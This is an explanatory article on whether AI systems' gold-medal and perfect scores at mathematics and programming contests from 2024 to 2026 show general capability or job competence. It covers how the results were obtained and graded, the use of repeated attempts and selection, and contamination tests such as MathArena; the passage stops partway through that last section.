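# Whether success in contests and exams shows that an AI system is generally capable or can do a job

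## The claim and the terms of the dispute

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers, each announced that a language model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school students. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, after training on a very large amount of text. Both systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the exact cutoff for gold. IMO graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025), prediction markets had put the odds of such a medal before the end of 2025 at under 20 percent, though their criteria were slightly stricter.

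Observers drew opposite lessons within days. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the result might come to look like a "moon-landing moment" for AI, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the work as part of "our main push towards general intelligence". *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), a survey of the reactions, includes both remarks. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus (2025) and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the scores "awfully impressive" but found the moon-landing comparison preposterous, since the programs had joined a 45-way tie for 27th place in a contest for teenagers. Neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones, so they argued that there was little reason to believe the methods would work on any other kind of problem.

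Scores have risen since. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect marks at the 2026 IMO. In November 2026, Bradford (2026) wrote in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* that there is "a solid argument that AI has solved the IMO". People still disagree about what follows from such scores, even though they no longer doubt that machines can get them.

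### Terms

Contest-style expertise means high scores on short, fully stated problems with an agreed standard of correctness, as in olympiads, programming contests and professional exams. General capability is ability that carries over to many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not trained on. Job-level competence, which is harder to measure with a test, means doing all of an occupation's work to the standard an employer or client accepts, including working from unclear instructions, completing long projects and correcting one's own errors.

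Psychologists who study tests supply two more terms. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on something outside the test. Construct validity is whether the test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have one without the other. If a model solves an olympiad problem because its training data contained a near copy, the score has poor construct validity as a measure of reasoning. But even if the model did reason its way to the proof, models that can do this may be no better than others at preparing a company's accounts. In that case the contest may measure reasoning well and still have no predictive validity for accountancy.

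Most of us take for granted that a person's contest and exam results predict what they can do elsewhere. David White, who considers himself a professional mathematician, wrote after the 2025 announcements that when he meets someone with an IMO gold, he immediately concludes that they are much better at mathematics than he is (his post is collected in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*). Much of the dispute is about whether the same inference is sound when the medallist is a program.

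Reports of contest results often use three technical terms. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) describes a reasoning model as a language model that works through a hard problem by breaking it into steps, checking its own work and changing its approach as it goes. Test-time compute is the computation used while answering, whether for longer reasoning, many parallel attempts, or selection among those attempts. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory, and runs and selects its attempts.

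A score depends on how a model was used as well as on the model itself. At a programming contest in September 2025, for example, OpenAI had two models generating solutions and used one of them to select which to submit, according to the company's statement as quoted by Willison (2025). The mathematician Terence Tao argued that human students who might miss a bronze medal under exam rules could reliably win gold if they had several days per problem, could work together, and had a team leader who submitted only the best attempt.

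### The contests

The IMO has run since 1959 and now draws more than 600 students from over 110 countries. According to the IMO's own description, it has six problems worth 7 points each, for a total of 42, and contestants get four and a half hours on each of two consecutive days to solve three of them. The problems come from secondary-school mathematics: algebra, combinatorics (counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. Contestants write proofs, often pages long, which experts grade. Medals are awarded by rank, and about 8 percent of contestants take gold, so the gold cutoff varies with the difficulty of the problems. Marcus notes that it was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

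The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Under its 2026 rules, contestants have five hours to solve three tasks on each of two days. According to the IOI's *Contest Rules* for 2025, each task is divided into subtasks worth part of the points, and a solution is normally source code that must run within set time and memory limits. A contestant can therefore earn points for a program that handles only the easier cases.

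In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of university students write programs to solve algorithmic problems, again under strict limits on running time. *OpenAI and Google win gold at ICPC'25* (pantdevesh, 2025) places the ICPC World Finals alongside the IOI at the top of competitive programming. The 2025 finals set 12 problems in five hours. A team whose program fails may submit another, and OpenAI's system needed nine submissions for the hardest problem.

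The annual AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo invite about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) explains the two divisions. In the algorithmic division, contestants must efficiently compute exact solutions to mathematically hard problems; the 2026 round had five problems and lasted seven hours. In the heuristic division, they work on one open-ended task and try to score as high as possible. That round lasted ten hours in 2025 and two days in 2026. The heuristic division differs from the other contests because no answer is simply correct, but it still fits the definition of contest-style expertise because the task is fully stated and everyone accepts the score as the measure of success.

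### The argument that the ability will carry over

Nobody seems to have published the optimistic case as a formal argument. Put together from what its proponents wrote and said in 2025, it runs roughly like this:

1. Contest problems demand sustained reasoning about questions the solver has not met before.
2. The systems that solved them were general models, and their developers improved them with general methods, not with techniques built for one contest.
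3. What general methods achieve in one hard field they will also achieve in other fields and on longer tasks.

Proponents conclude from these that contest results are evidence of general capability, and that systems able to do demanding jobs are on the way.

The best-known support for premise 1 is a ranking of four mathematics tests by the time a top human needs for one problem. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad effort, presented it in the announcement reprinted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025).

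| Test | Content | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | about 0.1 minute |
| MATH | Competition problems with a short final answer | about 1 minute |
| AIME | A US high-school contest; each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | about 10 minutes |
| IMO | Problems that require a full written proof | about 100 minutes |

The figures are rounded to show orders of magnitude. The AIME allows three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each, and the IMO allows 90 minutes per problem. AI systems progressed quickly from the shorter problems to the longer ones. Noam Brown, Wei's colleague, recalled that developers were still reporting GSM8K as a standard test in 2024.

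The minutes in Wei's ladder measure how long people take, which is separate from how long the model runs. Brown described the IMO model as thinking for hours, whereas OpenAI's first reasoning model had thought for seconds. In the stricter sense, a time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Wei's ladder is looser because it gives no success rate for its rungs.

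To support premise 2, Brown contrasted the olympiad system with earlier game-playing programs. Researchers had spent years building programs for Go, poker or the board game Diplomacy, each of which mastered one domain and did little else. The olympiad system, he wrote, was a reasoning model with new general-purpose techniques. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the project's three core researchers, he added that OpenAI had already used these techniques in other systems or planned to. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a similar change at Google. The company's 2024 entry needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language, and then two to three days of computation. The 2025 model read the official statements and wrote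 its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit.

Premise 3 rests largely on a claim about training. Developers improve reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The easiest rewards to use are verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a known answer or a passing test. Most paid work has no such check. Wei claimed progress beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards", because an olympiad proof runs to several pages and takes an expert to judge. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said in Scientific American that the ordinary work people want help with may be mostly correct with some errors, or correct but badly put, and that a system meant for such work has to learn from judgments of that kind. The argument is that if the new methods can do this for proofs, they can do it for reports and plans.

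In September 2025, after OpenAI's system had solved all 12 problems at the ICPC finals, the company's chief scientist made the most careful case that contest success shows general capability (Pachocki, 2025). He credited that summer's contest results to "a family of general reasoning models" and called those results perhaps the clearest benchmark of the year's progress. He valued the contests as "self-contained, time-boxed tests for the ability to discover new ideas". But he said the models ranked among the top humans only on well-specified questions and within about five hours. The next challenge, he wrote, was more open-ended problems that take much longer, with automated scientific discovery as the goal.

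One can also accept the argument in part, treating a medal as real evidence that still leaves a great deal open. In February 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had a bet on the IMO, wrote that an AI winning gold by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40. He expected a smaller increase if the system won without solving the hardest problem, which is how AI systems won gold in 2025.

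### The objections

The most obvious objection is that contest tasks are short. Jobs consist of projects that last weeks or years, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, among others, warned in 2025 against reading too much into problems that take an hour or two. This objection challenges the word "sustained" in premise 1 and the extension to longer tasks in premise 3. The proponents acknowledge the gap. Wei told Sequoia Capital that a research result takes about 1,500 hours and an olympiad problem 1.5, and he called the distance "very intimidating". By his own measure, that is a thousandfold increase, as large as the increase from grade-school sums to the IMO. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* offers a reason for optimism, which is that each further tenfold increase may come more easily than the one before. An IMO medal can't settle that conjecture, because it concerns much longer tasks.

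A second objection, aimed at premise 3, concerns checkable answers. Developers can train AI systems on whether a program passes its tests or a proof is correct, but most office work can't be checked in this way. Commenters under *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* denied that proofs are hard to verify, since one can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check every step. Another commenter replied that Brown only meant *harder* to verify than a numerical answer, which is true. Wei had said that mathematics suits AI research because readers can agree on whether a proof is correct, in a way they can't about a poem. More than a year later, Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* still gave verifiability as a reason AI had come so far in mathematics, and left open whether other fields would follow.

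Another objection is that the system has practised on similar problems. Past olympiad papers and their solutions are plentiful, and a system trained on thousands of them may be applying familiar patterns where a newcomer would have to invent a method. In the extreme case, called contamination, the training data contain the test problem itself or a close variant. This objection challenges premise 1, because the problems may be new to the system only in a weak sense, and premise 2, because heavy practice on one genre is a kind of specialisation. Luong and Lockhart openly state that Google trained its 2025 model further on theorem-proving data, gave it a curated set of good solutions, and included hints on approaching IMO problems in its instructions. Brown said that OpenAI had also collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data. Human contestants practise too. A related complaint is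 that setters design the problems to be solvable with techniques a keen high-school student would know. Bradford, himself a high-school student, reports hearing this complaint and disagrees with it.

Others point to a jagged profile, with very strong performance on some tasks and weak performance on others that people find easier. If machine abilities are distributed this way, premise 3 fails, because excellence at one task is little evidence of ability at a similar one. Yuchen Jin, another of the commentators in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, accepted that AI could win mathematics medals and beat people at competitive coding, but wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could act as a competent "intern" on a project with many steps.

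The last objection is that choosing a problem may be a separate skill from solving one. Contestants receive their questions, but a scientist or a manager has to decide which questions are worth asking. This is also an objection to premise 3. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, expressed a similar doubt that a machine medallist would be useful to researchers. Brown conceded that coming up with good problems was still a challenge for the models, though he saw no fundamental barrier.

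Proponents complain that sceptics keep changing what would convince them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss whatever AI has just done, claim that no one ever doubted it, and promise to reconsider when it does the next thing. It is hard to deny that some people do this. The complaint applies less to a sceptic who named a standard beforehand and kept to it, which requires the standard to be clear.

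### Two conclusions, often run together

"Generally capable" and "able to do a job" are different standards, and optimists tend to shift from one to the other when they argue. Altman's remark about general intelligence concerns the first. Jin's intern concerns the second, and Pachocki's hope of automating discovery more or less does too, since research is a job.

Being generally capable and being able to do a job do not imply each other. A program that could only read one kind of medical scan would not be generally capable, yet it might fully meet the standard for a job that consisted only of reading those scans. A system could also do respectably on almost any self-contained task and still be a bad employee, because it lost track of a project in the third week or followed an instruction it should have questioned. The claims can differ widely even within one field, such as programming. In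 July 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions at AtCoder, and Understanding AI ran that news under the line that human programmers "aren't obsolete — at least not yet".

The objections can be roughly divided by whether they challenge general capability or job-level competence. Practice and jaggedness mainly challenge general capability, because they suggest that the skill stays close to what the system was trained on. Even if a system had very broad abilities, short tasks and ready-made problems would still be reasons to doubt that it could do a job. Checkability is relevant to both claims, since it affects which skills developers can train and how much of an occupation consists of work that anyone can mark right or wrong.

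The two claims also need different evidence. To judge general capability, we need results on kinds of task very different from anything in the system's training, whereas competence at a job has to be judged from work that an employer or client has accepted or rejected.

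## How the medal results were obtained and graded, 2024 to 2026

The optimistic argument begins with contest scores, although they are neither of these kinds of evidence. How well the scores support that argument depends on how long each system ran, what tools it had, how many attempts it made and who marked the work.

### Days of computing in 2024

Google DeepMind used two specialised programs on the 2024 IMO problems. AlphaProof writes proofs only in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles only Euclidean geometry. Willison notes that people first translated the problems by hand. The programs then solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions for the company.

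Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, reviewed these proofs in a preview of the 2025 contest. It thought the extra days mattered little, since engineers can usually speed up a system once it works. It was less impressed by how AlphaProof had solved Problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved. The task was to prove that any function with one property must also have another. A person would first prove general facts about such functions, such as that they never take the same value twice, and build on those. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly, producing a long case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders resembles it. The two problems AlphaProof failed were both in combinatorics, and neither seems to allow this approach.

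The score for a complete, machine-checked solution to a very hard problem can still have poor construct validity. If the setters meant the problem to test invention and the program solved it without any, the seven points don't measure what they would measure in a student.

### Exam hours in 2025

A year later, conditions were much closer to those of the exam. OpenAI's model had the same time limits as the contestants and no tools or internet access, according to the announcement in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Google's model also had no tools or internet access. OpenAI said, as quoted by Willison, that three former medallists independently marked every proof and finalized a score only when all three agreed. The IMO officially certified Google's score, and Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores at International Math* (2025) treated this as the main difference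 between the two results.

The choice of marker matters most when a proof is unusual. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean proof along expected lines takes little time to grade. With a messy or unusual one, coordinators have to work out whether it is valid at all, and they need a common standard for how many points to deduct for a gap. OpenAI's proofs were unusual, at least in style, because they were written in clipped fragments that read more like working notes than a finished answer. A marker hired by the company therefore had more room for judgement than one would like. The marks still look sound, because both companies published their proofs for any competent mathematician to check, and Epoch AI later described all five as free of logical gaps.

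It is much harder to check how the companies got the proofs. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025), IMO president Gregor Dolinar said that the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computation the companies used, whether people had helped and whether anyone could reproduce the results. This applies to Google's score, which was certified, as much as to OpenAI's, because a coordinator cannot tell from a finished proof how many drafts came before it. The Decoder also reported critics' complaints that OpenAI had not disclosed its model's design, training data or costs.

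Even the wording of the prompt can matter. For example, according to the coordinator's piece, merely including the number 6 in a prompt for Problem 4 would amount to cheating, because the number features in the answer.

Terence Tao criticised such conditions by comparing AI entrants with students who get several days, teamwork and a selective leader. He also listed a leader who rewrites the problems in a more convenient form, as Google's experts had done in 2024, and one who quietly withdraws the team if its work is poor. He concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI entrants with each other, or with human contestants, when the entrants choose their own test conditions. Outsiders can't easily rule out quiet withdrawals. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI said that Google might publish an AlphaProof result only if it was impressive. If companies announce only their good results, the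 announced scores overstate how well such systems do on average.

### Contests that software can mark

In programming contests, software runs each submission against hidden tests, so the marking leaves little room for dispute, and the number of attempts matters more. At the IOI in August 2025, OpenAI's entry placed sixth when ranked against the 330 human contestants, with the same time limits and cap of 50 submissions. The entry was an ensemble in which several models wrote candidate programs and a selection step picked which ones to submit.

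A month later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC finals, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. Google's Gemini solved 10, and the best human team solved 11. For a human team, a rejected submission adds a time penalty, which affects only its ranking among teams that solved the same number of problems. The rejection also tells the team that its program is wrong. IMO contestants get no such feedback, and few jobs provide a judge who will reject eight wrong versions with little penalty before accepting the ninth.

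At AtCoder's finals in July 2026, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points in the algorithmic division, and the best human contestant scored 4,300. A margin like this is easier to interpret than a medal because both scores come from the same problems on the same scale.

Lean also lets software mark mathematics. At the 2025 IMO, the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs of five problems, and ByteDance's system solved four. According to Scientific American, both approaches still required specially written questions and days of computing, as in 2024. By December the formal systems were faster. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's program solved eight of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a six-hour contest for North American undergraduates, by the end of the contest and the other four over the following days.

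Axiom Math also published the time and computation used for each problem, which OpenAI and Google had not done at the IMO. The first three problems took 110, 185 and 165 minutes and between 6 and 8 million tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word). Those times add up to more than seven and a half hours, so the program must have worked on several problems at once to have solved eight by the end. The proofs were far longer than anything a student would write, with one running to 1,333 lines.

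### Full marks in 2026

Several AI systems got full marks on the 2026 IMO, but Jurnalul pointed out that only Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 went through the official grading. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, which is 42 points.

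Xiaohongshu obtained its perfect score at the maths Olympiad using an internal harness built around a branch of its model, according to the company's account as reported by van Weelie (2026) in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*. The model repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, described the entry as the lightest model in its family, which makes it sound as though a fairly small model had done the work by itself. The version released in August is not the one that took the exam, and it comes without the harness, so outsiders can't yet reproduce the most official perfect score. The use of tools also distinguishes this result from the no-tools results of 2025.

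Anthropic ran a better documented test of its model Claude Opus 5. According to the system card, a technical report on the model, Anthropic gave it each problem without tools or a harness and with a limit of 256,000 output tokens. That is less than a twentieth of what AxiomProver used on any of those three Putnam problems, though formal proofs are longer. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem. If an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic tried again with the model set to think less, which happened for one solution.

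A model wrote the marking scheme, and Anthropic checked it against published solutions. Three models then marked each solution separately, and a solution counted as correct only if all three accepted it, which they did for all 24. Two of the three were Anthropic's models, which is a weakness, but human experts also marked one preselected solution to each problem and gave each 7 out of 7. Anthropic chose the experts, as OpenAI had the year before.

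Deedy Das, an investor, reported four more perfect scores, for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Agents based on Claude graded these systems' answers.

### Why a medal is a poor unit

Medals go by rank, so the gold cutoff depends on how the human contestants do. It was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so a system that scored 30 every year would have won gold, then silver, then gold. In 2025 dozens of contestants scored exactly 35, and the organisers had to give gold to all of them or none. If they had set the cutoff higher, OpenAI and Google, whose systems also scored 35, would have announced silver medals for the same proofs.

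The cutoff also doesn't reflect how hard the problems are for AI systems. If one year's problems suit AI systems but are hard for teenagers, the cutoff falls in a year when the systems do well. Epoch AI made this point before the 2025 contest and looked at the actual problems afterwards.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On his scale, 25 is a medium problem, 40 is a hard one, and 50 is one he calls "brutal".

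| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | What the problem demands of a person | How the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Long routine work | Solved in the same way |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Following up the obvious ideas | Solved as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Analysis of cases | Solved as people do |
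| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Following up the obvious ideas | Solved as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Not even the right number |

A typical IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five of the six were rated 25 or below for difficulty, which had happened only one other time since 2000. The remaining one, Problem 6, was one of only three problems rated 50 in that period. AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024 with a laborious proof. The 2025 contest therefore had five problems at a level AI systems had already reached, one far above it, and none in between that could have shown progress. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals were at most a small step up in capability, and that the failure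 on Problem 6 ruled out only extremely fast progress.

The proofs mostly support this reading. Problem 3 concerns a function that satisfies a divisibility condition for every pair of whole numbers. Since any numbers can be put into the condition, it is natural to try primes, and this soon restricts the function so much that the answer follows. Both companies' models did this, as does Chen's reference solution. On Problem 6, the obvious guess, 4048, is far from the best possible, and no language model found the correct value. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model at least knew it didn't have the answer, which Epoch AI found plausible. If true, this matters more to whether anyone could rely on such a system at work than the seven points it lost.

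Problem 1, however, complicates the argument. It is about covering a triangular array of points with straight lines. People solve it by seeing that, once the triangle is large enough, one of the lines must run along a side. They then remove that line and repeat the reasoning on a smaller triangle. Chen proves this step in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they can't picture the triangle shrinking.

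Chen rates Problem 1 at 5, the easiest of the six, yet no publicly available model solved it when the testing group MathArena tried them. His ratings measure difficulty for people, and here they were a poor guide to difficulty for machines. This weakens the inference that solving problems rated 25 or below shows nothing new. Solving Problem 1 may have been one of the real advances of 2025, even if the new models succeeded only because they had more time to think, as Epoch AI guessed.

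Each company could submit only one solution to each problem, and all five solutions were complete. Mathematicians agree closely on what makes a proof valid, though nobody can automatically check one written in ordinary language. Epoch AI also conceded that a system that meets such a standard at the first submission has learned something about quality that is hard to reduce to an answer key. This concession is more important for this dispute than the ratings, and it is a modest form of premise 3 of the optimistic case. Epoch AI thought it relevant far beyond mathematics, to any work that people can judge when they see it but can't easily verify.

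### Attempts and selection

Even a system that submits only one proof can first write many privately and choose the one it rates highest. Emily Riehl, the mathematician who wrote the Scientific American piece, objected, much as Tao did, that human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed this.

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 10 percent and 32 attempts, this is about 97 percent. But the system still has to identify a correct proof among the attempts, and if it picked at random it would be right only 10 percent of the time.

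If 10 percent of a system's proofs are correct, and its checker accepts 80 percent of the correct proofs and 5 percent of the wrong ones, then 64 percent of the accepted proofs are correct. The share is that low because wrong proofs are so much more common. A stricter checker that accepts only half of the correct proofs and 1 percent of the wrong ones raises the share to about 85 percent. Rejecting more correct proofs matters little when the system has many attempts to choose from.

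MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, built a search method called MaxProof in which one model writes proofs, criticises them and repairs the faults. Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair* credits MaxProof's success to a deliberately strict checker, which rejects some good proofs to avoid rewarding bad ones. The model scored 27 on the 2025 IMO problems in one attempt and 35 with the search. On the 2026 US olympiad, the search raised its score from 26 to 36. The IMO problems had been public for some time by then, so the model's scores on them may overstate its ability, but this matters less for the gain from searching because the same model produced both scores.

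Choosing the best of several finished attempts is often not enough to score well. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) tested three commercial models on the 2025 IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.6 percent, Grok-4 21.4 percent and GPT-5 38.1 percent, even when each picked the best of 32 candidate solutions. Huang and Yang then had each model write a proof, check it for errors and revise it in a loop. Without further training, each model solved five of the six problems this way. GPT-5 was released after the contest, so contamination is harder to rule out for it than for the other two. When Epoch AI discussed the Gemini result in August 2025, nobody had independently verified it, but Epoch AI thought it was consistent with the other evidence.

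If Huang and Yang are right, much of the gap between a commercial model and a gold medal in 2025 came from how the model's work was organised. This weakens the claim that the medals marked a sudden leap in the underlying models. It also makes the ability less special, since anyone with access to a good model could have had it.

GenCluster, a method that Nvidia researchers published in 2025, does something similar for programming. It has a model write a very large number of programs, runs them on test inputs, and groups together those with the same outputs. The model then ranks the groups by comparing programs from each, and GenCluster submits programs from the top groups in turn, up to the IOI's limit of 50 submissions. Using this method, gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems. Its score rose steadily as the researchers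 gave it more computation.

More attempts do not always help. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's smaller models 100 times on a combinatorics problem from 2024, and it failed every time. If a model lacks the necessary idea, its attempts are not independent in the way the formula assumes, and a better checker does not help because none of the attempts is correct.

An employer who receives a correct report has no reason to care how many drafts the system discarded, as long as the price is acceptable and the system did the discarding itself, so selection is not simply cheating. The employer should worry about whether selection would work on a report. A program can be tested by running it, and a careful reader can find the flaws in a proof. Where mistakes are harder to detect, a system could produce a hundred drafts and have no good way to choose among them.

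### What the cheap runs change

The coding-software company Cline set out to find the lowest price at which an AI model could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (Cline, 2026) reports results for eight publicly available models, each given only the problem statement and a tool for submitting an answer. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Points on Problems 1 to 6 | Total | Price of best run (US dollars) |
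|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 42 | 3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 41 | 17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 35 | 5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | 30 | 0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | 21 | 2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 16 | 0.23 |

Together, the best runs of all eight models cost about 30 dollars, so it is hard to maintain that olympiad gold requires secret models and enormous computing budgets. Dolinar's other worries are also much less convincing. The models are public and Cline published the full record of each solution, so a sceptic can look for human help or repeat the experiment.

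The concern about repeated attempts remains, and it is more serious for Cline's results than for the earlier ones. The company ran each model several times and kept the best mark on each problem. A contestant, or a system that selects its own answer, has to choose before seeing the marks, whereas Cline chose afterward. Its prices cover only the best run. DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared the cutoff by one point with three full solutions and nine points of partial credit, which human graders at the IMO give sparingly. The claim of "gold for 12 cents" is therefore weak. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score is better supported, since Cline notes that other groups have reproduced it under different settings.

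Anthropic's experiment is the better answer to Riehl and Tao on this point. All 24 of Claude Opus 5's solutions passed, so a selection step could not have improved the result. Four perfect sets in a row are also much stronger evidence of reliability than the single submissions of 2025.

Marking remains a weak spot. In Cline's test, two models marked the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. No human marked them. Das's Claude-based graders gave Kimi K3 42 points, but it scored 35 in Cline's test, even with the best of several attempts counted. The harness, chance or lenient marking might explain the difference, but seven points is the value of a whole problem and, in 2025, separated a perfect score from the minimum for gold. Scores awarded only by AI graders therefore need a margin of error of at least seven points.

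A perfect score in 2026 includes the hardest problems on the paper, so Epoch AI's complaint about the 2025 problems doesn't directly apply. The median human contestant in 2026 scored zero on Problem 3 and on Problem 6. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored the full 42 points, so the IMO can no longer separate them or measure how much harder a problem either could solve.

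## Tests on newly released problems: reasoning or recall

Even a perfect score is weak evidence of reasoning if the problems were in the model's training data. Olympiad papers and their solutions go online soon after the exam, and developers train models on text from the internet. To distinguish reasoning from recall, researchers can test a model on problems that appeared after its training ended, or change a known problem and see whether the model still solves it.

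### Degrees of contamination

Contamination is worst when the training data contain the exact problem and its answer, because a model can then reproduce the answer without doing any mathematics. A milder case is when the training data contain another version of the problem, perhaps in a different language, reworded, or with different numbers. The model then has to recognise the problem and adapt the known solution, which takes some skill, but much less than finding a solution would. In the mildest case, the problem is new but can be solved with a technique that appears hundreds of times in the training data. For example, a solver who has worked through many problems on functions and divisibility will try prime numbers out of habit, and doing so helped a lot on Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO.

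Disguised versions of old problems are hard to avoid even in a new contest. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used an AI research tool to search the web for earlier versions of problems from two contests held in February 2025. They found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 problems they used from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). These were mostly the easier problems, so the researchers thought the overall results were sound.

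A developer can also contaminate a test without training on any of its problems. If a company tries several versions of a model on a public test and releases the one that scores best, that score will overstate the model's ability.

### How MathArena tests a model

MathArena, a project by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, tests models on mathematics contest problems as soon as they appear. Contest organisers already check their problems for originality, so the researchers do not have to invent new ones. In 2025 they tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

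The researchers copy the problems into a standard format and check them for errors. They then run the models using each developer's recommended settings, usually within hours of the contest and always within a few days. Each model answers every problem four times and its score is the average, so one lucky attempt counts no more than the others. Cline's method instead keeps the best mark on each problem.

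If the answer is a number or a formula, a program extracts it and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the official one, so $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}/2$ both pass. A language model makes the same comparison, and a person reviews every case where the program and the model disagree. For proofs, human experts write a marking scheme with partial credit, and two of them mark each proof independently without being told which model wrote it.

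Testing a model soon after a contest protects against contamination only if the model was released before the contest. MathArena flags models released afterward, but these include most of the top scorers in its 2025 results. GPT-5, for example, averaged 91 percent on four final-answer contests from the first half of 2025. OpenAI released it in August 2025, so its training data could have included all four contests.

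### Inflated scores on AIME 2024

Balunovic and colleagues looked for signs of recall by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same contest. One edition may be harder, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose students at a certain rank scored 60 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. A model that scored 50 percent in 2025 should have scored about 60 percent in 2024. If it scored 75 percent, the extra 15 points must come from something other than difficulty.

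Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on the HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that the HMMT is less prominent, so its problems are less likely to be in training data. Contamination explains this pattern better than a general difference in how models and students respond to a new exam, which should have affected both contests.

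An excess of 10 to 20 points is a good reason to stop quoting AIME 2024 scores, but it is too small to explain the progress of reasoning models. On the HMMT of February 2025, models from before September 2024 scored under 10 percent. The first reasoning models, which also came out before the contest, did much better, and they can't have remembered problems that were still unpublished.

Contest scores also predict one another. Model rankings on AIME, HMMT and a Carnegie Mellon contest all had correlations above 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But these three contests are very similar, so the correlations are little evidence that the scores predict performance outside competition mathematics.

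### Publicly available models at the 2025 IMO

Proofs are a better test than numerical answers because a model can reach a correct number by guessing or by extending a pattern. After the 2025 IMO, MathArena tested six models that anyone could use on its problems. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and MathArena graded the winning proof. The researchers repeated this four times and averaged the marks.

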